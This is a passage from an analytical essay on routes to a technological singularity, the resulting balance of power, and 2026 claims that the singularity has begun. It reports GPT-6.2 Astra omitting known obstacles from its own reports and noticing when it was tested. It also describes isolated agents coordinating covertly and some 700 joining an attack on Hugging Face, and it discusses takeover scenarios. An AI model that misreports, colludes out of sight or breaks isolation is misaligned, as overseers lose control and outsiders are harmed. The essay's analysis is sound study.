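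The second case now looks more likely, because brain data are a greater obstacle than computers. Sandberg had hoped that scanning work would bring uploads early, while hardware was still expensive, but he warned that neuroscience might hold them back and create the same overhang.

Even after an abrupt start, uploads might progress more slowly than AI. Engineers can't easily redesign a brain they have only copied, so uploads would have trouble using the fastest of the three loops on themselves. They would have to rely on better chips and more factories, which are also the weak point in Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling.

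### Surgery and meetings

For merger, A would be the quality of the brain implants and L the work of the researchers who use them. A better implant helps only after it has passed medical trials, surgeons have fitted it and people have learned to use it. As a hypothetical example, if each generation took five years and doubled what its users could do, a thousandfold gain would take fifty years. The first few generations seem unlikely to go much faster than that.

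Surgery also limits how many people can get implants. Neuralink had 21 people in its trials after two years, and if that number doubled every year, it would take more than fifteen years to reach a million. Biological minds run at a fixed rate, as Salamon (2011) noted, so only the artificial part of a merged mind would gain from faster hardware. A processor running at two billion cycles per second completes 500 million cycles in the quarter of a second a person takes to react, so the artificial part has to wait whenever it needs a decision from the brain. The faster it becomes, the larger the share of its time it spends waiting. Embryo selection would be even slower.

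People could remove the delay by leaving more and more decisions to the artificial part. Progress could then be as fast as with AI, because AI would be doing the work.

A network of people can grow more capable only as fast as it gains members or organises them better. There are about eight billion people, and most already have phones, so new connections can't add much. Organisation improves slowly too. A new law, university or market may take years to set up, and it can be decades before anyone knows whether it works. A purely human collective could therefore change history over generations, but is unlikely to do so within one.

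AI agents would face fewer of these delays, but they would still have to divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times. Only so many researchers can do useful work at once. Trammell calls the means of raising that number "parallelization technology", which includes simulators that run many tests in parallel and software for coordinating AI agents.

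If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it doesn't limit them. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves no faster than steady exponential growth requires, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate forever.

This applies to every trigger that works by multiplying minds, including uploads, but it matters most for collective transcendence, which works entirely through better organisation. AI agents might start with a large advantage because they can share code and experimental results without years of education. But like the copies of Ava, they have the same blind spots as one another, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

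Nathan Lambert expects the problem to persist. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that each addition of agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Trammell proposes an experiment that could help settle this. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time.

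### Pace and warning

The speed of a singularity may not determine how much warning people get. Researchers would probably emulate a mouse years before they uploaded a human, and the mouse emulation would be widely known. Brain implants have to go through public medical trials. AI research, however, happens largely inside companies, and Forethought warns that by the time they notice their software progress accelerating, it may be too late to start preparing. It recommends that companies measure this progress regularly and share the results with trusted outsiders.

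In the table, an asterisk marks an inference from the evidence above rather than a published estimate.

| Trigger | Main bottleneck | Plausible pace once it starts | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, through software alone | Computing power for experiments, and training time | Software doubles every month or two at first (Forethought); a thousandfold gain in eight months to two years* | Months to a few years* |
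| Superhuman AI, with chips and factories | Building factories | Starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and later doubles in months or less (Forethought) | Several years* |
| Uploads, early and on expensive hardware | Cost of running each upload | Decades* | Ten years or more* |
| Uploads, late and on cheap hardware | Scanning and neuroscience before the start; factories afterwards | Economy doubles about monthly (Hanson); more likely every few years until factories are quicker to build* | Several years, from the first emulated mammal* |
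| Merger | Surgery, learning and the speed of the brain | Decades* | Decades* |
| Collective of people | Institutions and population | Generations* | Long, but people might not recognise the change* |
| Collective of AI agents | Coordination and steps that must happen in order | Months to decades, depending on how fast coordination improves* | Months to a few years* |

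## What the world after each would be like

Two singularities could move at the same speed and still lead to very different worlds. The main differences are who holds power afterwards, what happens to people who stay as they are, what counts as a person, and how much of this anyone can foresee.

### Who would be in charge

Good's hopes for the ultraintelligent machine depended on it being docile. Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would not be humanity's "tool", he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

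But people, unlike the rabbits in the comparison, will choose how to build and train the more intelligent being. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so even a machine vastly cleverer than people could have the goal of serving them. The hard part is giving it that goal and checking that it has it. Vinge also argued that built-in rules strict enough to work would make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This is a serious problem for a machine that has to ask permission before every step. It would matter less for one that shared its owners' goals, but nobody yet knows how to build such a machine reliably.

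Even if a superhuman AI were obedient, someone would have to control it. Bostrom contrasted a world that one power dominates, which he called a "singleton", with a "multipolar" world of many competing powers. Which one results depends largely on the leader's head start. If AI doubled in capability every month, a rival three months behind would have an eighth of the leader's capability, compared with 92 percent if it doubled every two years.

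A singleton could be a government, a company or the machine itself. It could end wars and arms races, but if its aims were bad, nobody could correct them. In a multipolar world no one has that much power, but everyone has to keep up with everyone else. Vinge imagined two states with secret military projects, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few final hours, in which both take enormous risks. He thought this might be an extinction event.

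In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed two steps that he hopes would keep power divided. First, developers would solve the alignment problem by guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then they would make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating too much of it in any person, company or country. The first step is much the same as Good's docility. The second requires whoever has the first superintelligence to give up a huge advantage. Altman also treats access as if it were control, but a company could sell access to everyone and still keep its best model for itself.

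In an upload economy, power would come from money and numbers. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, so whoever chose those few dozen people would have enormous influence. He also expected that "one man, one vote" might need to change substantially. If every copy could vote, a candidate with a million spare computers could run copies of herself on them and win with their votes. Giving each family of copies a single vote would force millions of people with separate lives to share it.

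After a merger, power would probably go to whoever could afford the first good implants, and they could use their extra intelligence to stay ahead. In a collective, it would go to whoever could change the network's rules, and that might be only a few members.

### People who stay as they are

Vinge thought that superhuman minds might wipe out humanity, but he didn't consider this the scariest possibility. He drew an analogy with the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of about human level, for example as parts of themselves. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite human, but so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital. None would be flesh-and-blood people, though they might be the closest thing left. The best he hoped for unaltered humans was kind treatment, and perhaps the appearance of being "masters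 of godlike slaves".

Superhumans might also leave people alone. In a 1998 exchange, the physicist Michael Nielsen compared superhumans and people to people and bacteria, and Vinge agreed that humans don't really dominate bacteria. He added that superhumans might prefer to live somewhere else, such as the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck on Earth. The novelist Gregory Benford expected superhumans to depend on ordinary people for physical power, which would give people something to bargain with. Vinge thought superhumans would soon have their own infrastructure. In that case, being ignored wouldn't be very safe, since people have wiped out many species without meaning to, by using the land those species lived on.

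Altman expects far less disruption. He wrote that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks people will find new ones because they are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He pointed out that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly won't be.

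Altman's main precedent is the industrial revolution, when people did find new work, but the machines of that time still needed workers. Bostrom compared workers to horses, which carriages and ploughs made more useful but cars and tractors replaced. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so Altman may be right as long as they keep those rights, but they will keep them only if whoever controls the machines lets them. Altman's more specific predictions stop around 2035, though Fortune (2026) reported in July that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had begun to think about what comes after superintelligence.

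Hanson expected people who don't become widely copied uploads to leave a "rich but marginalized lineage". They would live on their investments, and a huge population of hard-working uploads might wonder why it should go on paying them. Hanson answered by comparing the uploads to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because they know that blond people might be next and some of their best friends are tall. He therefore wanted uploads to live and trade among ordinary people under the same institutions, and he warned against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. He noted that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

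Differences in speed could make friendships between uploads and humans difficult. To an upload running a thousand times faster than a human, a sentence that takes five seconds to say lasts 83 minutes. Uploads could slow down to talk, but they and humans would still have much less in common than short people and tall people do.

### Would uploads keep human values?

Uploads begin with human values, which is why some people who fear AI find them attractive. But copying selects among those values. Suppose one upload in a hundred cares only about work, and each round of copying turns every upload of that kind into three and every other upload into two. After 12 rounds, the uploads that care only about work are a majority. After 24, they are more than 99 percent of the population.

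Everyone in that population still has values that some human once had, but the mix is very different. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, yet he expected few uploads to have any. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a child's brain, and even later a child would be a poor investment compared with a copy of a skilled adult.

Hanson also expected some people to try altering uploads with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and to rerun the experiment from the same starting point until it worked. He hoped the natural variety of human values would make this unnecessary. Variety might also increase again within a large family of copies, since he thought someone with a million copies would try even harder to be different.

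The human origin of uploads therefore protects better against alien goals than against an unpleasant mix of human ones. Governments could restrict copying to keep the mix closer to today's, but a country that allowed unlimited copying would grow faster.

### Where one person ends

Copying makes it harder to apply Moravec's idea that a person is a pattern. Suppose Anna makes a copy of herself, and the two Annas wake up in different rooms. Each remembers Anna's whole life, so each has an equal claim to be her. But they soon have different thoughts, and they can't both be identical to Anna without being identical to each other.

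People could settle practical questions by agreeing on rules before they are copied. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer keeps her painting, her spouse and her job, while her copy starts from scratch. Crime is harder to deal with. If a copy made on Monday robs a bank on Friday, the original remembers nothing of it, though she might have done the same in its place. Hanson thought one workable rule, perhaps not the best, would be to hold every copy responsible and let families insure themselves against fines, but insurance could not spare anyone a prison sentence.

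Merging creates the opposite problem. Vinge expected superhuman minds to join parts of their egos, and their self-awareness to grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Ten engineers might become one mind for an afternoon to design a bridge, then separate with some of each other's memories. It would then be hard to say who was responsible for the design if the bridge fell down.

Vinge wondered whether the bandwidth between minds could help distinguish oneself from others. The two halves of a human brain communicate through about 200 million nerve fibres and normally count as one person, while a couple who talk all day still count as two. By that test, being one person is a matter of degree, and whether linked minds count as one could change several times a day.

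If minds were no longer separate and unchanging, people would have to rethink consent, punishment and fair shares, which depend on knowing who is who. But pain would still be bad, however many minds shared it. Vinge therefore went too far when he concluded that the new era would be too different for ordinary ideas of good and evil, which assume separate, unchanging minds with narrow links between them. He himself expected some ethical ideas to survive.

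Even someone who never merged with anyone would change greatly if she lived long enough. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. He thought it would have to keep growing to live forever, and asked what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the person it once was. But an adult has little in common with herself at two, and hardly anyone thinks of growing up as a kind of death, so gradual growth seems less of a threat to identity than sudden copying or merging.

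### How much anyone can foresee

In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's account of the singularity, and 13 did. They most often criticized Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge retreated to his milder claim that progress would be less understandable. Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" wasn't meant literally.

Finney argued on the Extropians list that even insects can predict people well enough for their own purposes. A butterfly avoids large animals, which sometimes saves it from a collector. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived around humans without understanding them. But insects have had a very long time to adapt to large animals, and that didn't prepare them for insecticide. People would have no experience with superhumans.

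The answer also depends on who is forecasting. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon. A horizon recedes as one approaches it, so people who merged with machines might always see a little further ahead. Kurzweil expects people to keep up this way, but it won't help anyone who stays unaltered.

Hanson forecasts the upload era with ordinary economics. That works best when there are many competitors who want fairly familiar things, and the trigger largely determines whether this will be so:

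| World | Many competitors? | Familiar wants? | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Yes | Yes, until someone alters them | Hanson |
| Many superhuman AIs | Yes | Not necessarily | Hanson on prices, Vinge on most other things |
| One dominant superhuman AI | No | Only if its makers succeeded | Vinge |
| Merged minds | Unclear, if they can join and separate | At first | Hanson early on, Vinge later |
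| A network of ordinary people | Yes | Yes | Hanson |

If there are many superhuman AIs, we can still predict, without knowing what they are thinking, that human lawyers will earn little if anyone can rent an AI lawyer for a dollar an hour. But we can't predict from this what the AIs will do with their wealth if they are free to spend it. If a single AI dominates, even competition won't limit what happens.

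In 1998, Bostrom suggested another way to predict what the world would be like. Minds powerful enough to reshape it will do so according to their values, so anyone who knows those values knows roughly what to expect. This could work well if the makers of the first superhuman AI gave it the values they intended, but it wouldn't help much if they made a mistake, which is when people would most need a warning.

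### Which order would be safer

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route to the singularity because people would take part in it, but in the end he was sure only that it might give them more options. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", he wrote, and humans have evolved to see competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch might be much kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive. But nothing guarantees this, and developers now train AI on vast amounts of text written by humans, who were shaped by that struggle.

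Chalmers still wanted human-based systems to come first because of their values, and supporters of uploading also give practical reasons. Fast uploads could check AI systems' work at a speed no biological human can match. If uploads already did most difficult work, companies would have less reason to build superhuman AI. Governments would also get practice in policing large computers, since uploads would want protection from kidnappers. Hanson imagined that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions of copies and torture them into working as slaves.

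Opponents of brain-emulation research think that it does more harm than good. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can't go from nothing to a whole human brain in one step. They will first learn to emulate parts of it or to reproduce some of the ways it learns.
2. If these partial results are useful, AI developers will use them long before anyone has uploaded a person.
3. A partial emulation may have some of the brain's abilities without a complete human character. It could therefore make AI more powerful without making it any kinder.
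4. The research does harm until it succeeds completely, and it will probably get stuck before then.

Secrecy could weaken the second step, but such a large project would be hard to keep secret. Researchers could instead choose carefully which parts of the brain to study. Maps of the circuits behind compassion or loneliness, for example, might help designers give AI better motives without revealing much about how the brain learns.

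The opponents are right that partial emulations will come first. They are less clearly right about how useful these will be, because recent AI has borrowed little from neuroscience. A bigger problem for the uploads-first plan is that it needs governments to hold AI back for decades. Governments able to do that could make AI safer without uploads, by giving researchers those decades to work on alignment.

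Hanson wanted uploading to come sooner for a different reason. If uploads arrived late, on cheap hardware, the first few would have a bigger advantage over everyone who followed, so he expected a delay to make the transition more unequal as well as more sudden.

Biologically enhanced humans would probably arrive slowly, and Vinge thought that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". But cleverer researchers would be better at building dangerous AI as well as at making AI safe. They would reduce the danger only if they were also wiser or better at cooperating. A faster route could also easily overtake this one. Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government feared the singularity, because each advance in automation gives someone an advantage, and banning one only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

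### How one trigger could lead to the others

Whichever trigger came first would probably bring the others closer. Superhuman AI could finish the neuroscience needed for uploads and brain implants. Altman imagined a materials breakthrough one year and "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" the next, after which some people would choose to "plug in". Uploads or enhanced humans could do the research that leads to superhuman AI. A network of AI agents might design a single mind that outperformed the whole network. A century later, the same kinds of minds might exist regardless of which trigger came first.

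Whichever arrives first could still have a lasting effect on the others. If uploads built superhuman AI, they would choose its goals and would probably own the computers it ran on. If AI developed uploading instead, the AI or its owners could decide whom to scan, how many copies to allow and what work the uploads did. Both worlds would contain uploads and superhuman AI, but uploads would have far more freedom in the first.

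A dominant power could also keep some of these minds from existing. An AI that wanted to protect its goals would have reason to stop anyone from building a rival, and perhaps to stop humans from enhancing themselves. In a world of many powers, no one could enforce such a ban everywhere, and someone would probably develop any technology that offered a large enough advantage. The trigger therefore matters most if the first mover gets far enough ahead to control what others can build. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which even something small can start. He thought people could still influence its course by setting the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

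## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several of the people building AI announced that the singularity had already begun, but most of them didn't explain what they meant by it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, wrote in his blog post *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that as far as he knew, none of them had defined the word and nobody but him had bothered to ask.

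### Who said it

Elon Musk made the claim at least three times, on different grounds each time. David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote that AI coding tools let him finish more projects in one holiday than in a decade. Musk replied in January that 2026 was the year of the singularity, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *נקודת האל-חזור* (2026), an Israeli news report. Holz's experience shows how fast one programmer can now work, but it is little evidence of whether AI is improving itself. The same report cites studies in which coding assistants made developers 26 to 55 percent faster, a much smaller gain than Holz described.

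In late July Musk wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and that people were in the singularity, as reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Being superhuman at many things falls well short of Good's machine, which has to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

On 22 November Musk went further, writing that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcoming his readers to the singularity. He was replying to a post about a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A researcher at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk didn't say which model he meant or give any specific evidence.

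Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered him within hours. He found it odd to have superintelligence but no car that can drive itself everywhere, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match what an eight-year-old does without training. The 17-year-olds, however, have already had years of practice at seeing and moving. These examples count against any claim that AI is better than people at everything. They count less against Good's loop, because a machine could design better machines without being able to drive, but they are more relevant to the slower loop that runs through robot factories.

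Sam Altman had moved in the same direction as Musk. In January 2025 he wrote that he was near the singularity but unsure which side of it he was on. In July 2026 he said on the "Relentless" podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Axios took him and the others to mean that machines have begun to speed up their own evolution. But it added that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers.

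Others were more careful. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which is partly a forecast because it assumes that the singularity will follow. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", as Outlook India reported. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers to talk about "the AI exponential".

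Marcus attributes the claims to chief executives' habit of making outlandish statements. The executives have something to sell, which is a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. It implies that prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof that he said he discovered with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

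News reports disagreed about whether the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* treated the claim as unconfirmed but quoted the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who had already verified the code on his own computer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* suggested that a review would probably take weeks. Outlook India called the hypothesis unsolved and mentioned only a partial result: an unreleased version of Claude had improved a related bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

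The review took a day. A proof in Lean can mislead if the code proves something other than the claimed statement, or if it exploits a fault in the software that checks it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities certified the proof of the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

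Five days after his announcement, other researchers at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of them about 76,000 lines long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked that version and found no errors, according to *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an article on the website Techno-Science. Alpöge had meanwhile apologised for joking that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long.

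The theorem is therefore about as secure as a new theorem can be. Claude's share of the credit is less certain, because a checker doesn't show who found a proof. The account comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic and published it in the week that the company went public. He says he chose the approach, which builds on a proof that Sergei Stepanov gave in 1969 for a simpler related problem. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. By the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

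International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof. That makes it hard to believe that Alpöge did most of the work and gave Claude the credit.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so in this one task Claude did something no human had managed. But failed attempts do less harm in mathematics than in most tasks. An AI can produce a thousand bad proofs and still succeed on the next attempt, because Lean easily rejects the bad ones, whereas an AI driver that crashes once in a thousand trips is useless. The same technology could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis long before it satisfied LeCun. Alpöge also used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't find out whether it is as good at other tasks.

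Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI. How far this holds depends on how much of AI research has quick, reliable tests. Some of it does, since anyone can time a program on a chip or measure how long a small model takes to train. But it may take months of training to learn whether an idea works at full size, and nobody has a test like Lean for whether a research question is worth asking.

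### How much of AI research does AI do?

The best direct evidence on Good's loop comes from the companies themselves. They choose what to measure, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate these shares. The effect on speed may be modest. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the other 74 percent at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the remaining work could raise that figure, but Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI.

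OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models.

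OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 percent of their team's computing power and 40 percent of its staff. A team that lost 40 percent of its staff but kept all its computers should lose at most about 40 percent of its output. If agents make up for that loss, then as a rough estimate they multiply output by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same reasoning gives 1.4 for computing power. With Ho and Whitfill's weights of one-third for people and two-thirds for computing, the gain is only about 20 to 25 percent for either answer. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, and the heaviest users may gain far more than the median, but the answers fit Anthropic's finding quite well.

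Other figures measure how much people use AI, which is a poor guide to how much research they get from it. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent workdays OpenAI published in September counts how long agents run, and that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching increase in scientific output. Researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, but they also had much more computing power by then.

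In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the first publicly available model to reach that level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes this category as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. "High" is a step below "Critical", which the model reaches in cybersecurity. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the rating from OpenAI's safety documents and lists the tests behind it. They include finding out why real OpenAI experiments failed, writing faster programs for an OpenAI chip and reducing the training time of a small language model. He calls the improvement on the last test a huge jump, but doesn't think the tests alone give a great picture.

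The rating reflects what the model can do in such tests and doesn't show how much OpenAI's research has sped up. The same documents report that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and that it showed more signs of recognising when people were testing it. As AI does more of the research and more of the rating, these habits could make the loop look stronger or weaker than it is.

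A feedback loop can speed up progress without sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the loop in AI research was still of this kind, though the estimate seemed to be rising.

Investors and researchers are betting that it will keep rising. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues left in August to start Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine-learning research and to use the system first on its own designs. Axios also reported that Lilian Weng had joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that nobody should take its measurements to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. The bets show what well-informed people expect, which is weaker evidence than a measured speed-up.

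### Eight definitions

The claim that the singularity has begun is easier to judge with one definition at a time.

| Definition | What people would observe | What they observe in late 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology improves faster and faster | Agents' success on short research tasks doubled in seven months; the best overall index shows no clear break in its trend | Yes, but long before 2026 |
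| Feedback loop | Each AI speeds up research on the next, by more each time | AI does a growing share of the research; no sustained doubling of its pace at Anthropic | In part, but it doesn't yet sustain itself |
| Superhuman intellect | One system beats the best humans at nearly all intellectual work | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis; agents that fail alone at over half of two-to-four-hour research tasks | No |
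| Prediction horizon | Good forecasters fail across many subjects, even on broad outcomes | At least one spectacular miss | Not shown |
| New era of economic growth | World output doubles in months, or at most a few years | The last measured doubling took nineteen years | No |
| Uploading | Copies of human minds earn more than they cost to run | A partial model of a fly's brain in a virtual body | No |
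| Merger | Implants add to people's ability to think | Implants let a few paralysed patients move cursors or produce speech | No |
| Collective mind | A network outperforms its members and improves its own organisation | Hundreds of AI agents coordinate without permission; Evans and colleagues say the explosion is already here | Disputed |

Accelerating change is the easiest definition to meet, and Ulam and von Neumann thought it already applied in their lifetimes. Setting 2026 apart would require evidence that progress has departed from its earlier trend. Mowshowitz found it hard to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra was above the trend or on it in OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. He also warned that Anthropic's apparent acceleration might partly reflect the company catching up with its rivals.

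Even OpenAI claimed less than Musk did about superhuman intellect. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can learn and reason about as well as a person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, but 62.7 percent without special software that its rivals couldn't use. The foundation behind the puzzles said that solving them all wouldn't prove a system was an AGI, because they are much simpler than the real world. Astra's training is more relevant to Good's loop. Other models played a significant role in supervising it, which was a first for OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*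 (2026).

The case for a prediction horizon rests largely on surprise. Yudkowsky wrote that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That was an embarrassing miss, but a forecaster whose best guess is 2035 should still allow some chance of 2026, and people who make many forecasts will sometimes see an unlikely one come true. At Vinge's horizon, experienced forecasters would do no better than chance across the technology questions they used to answer well, which one theorem can't establish. The proof also surprised people about when AI would do something, whereas Vinge was more concerned that nobody would be able to predict what superhuman minds would do next.

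Marcus considers another popular definition of the singularity, that technological growth escapes human control. He replies that people can still switch the machines off and mostly choose not to, out of greed. OpenAI's decision to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns supports him. But if no company leaves the race, even though each could, the race may be out of anyone's control in practice, as Vinge expected.

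The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is the main evidence cited for both loss of control and a collective mind. OpenAI's agents broke into it in July during a test of their hacking skills. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Marcus points out that a human launched the test, and thinks that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards would have prevented the attack. He is probably right, but that doesn't explain the agents' coordination, which no human planned. Still, there is no sign that cooperating made the agents better at improving their own organisation, which an intelligence explosion would require.

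Economic growth would be the hardest evidence of a singularity to dispute. If the world economy doubled every month, as Hanson expects in an em economy, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. Even a doubling every few years would be unmistakable. Marcus points to a *Wall Street Journal* report that major employers, after holding back on hiring because of economic uncertainty or faith in AI, now want to expand their staff at least modestly. Some executives cited the costs and limitations of AI as the reason. These companies have yet to find the cheap substitute for human labour on which Hanson's forecast depends. Even if a singularity had begun, the economy would probably react late, since a company can start using a better model in a day but may need years to reorganise its work around it.
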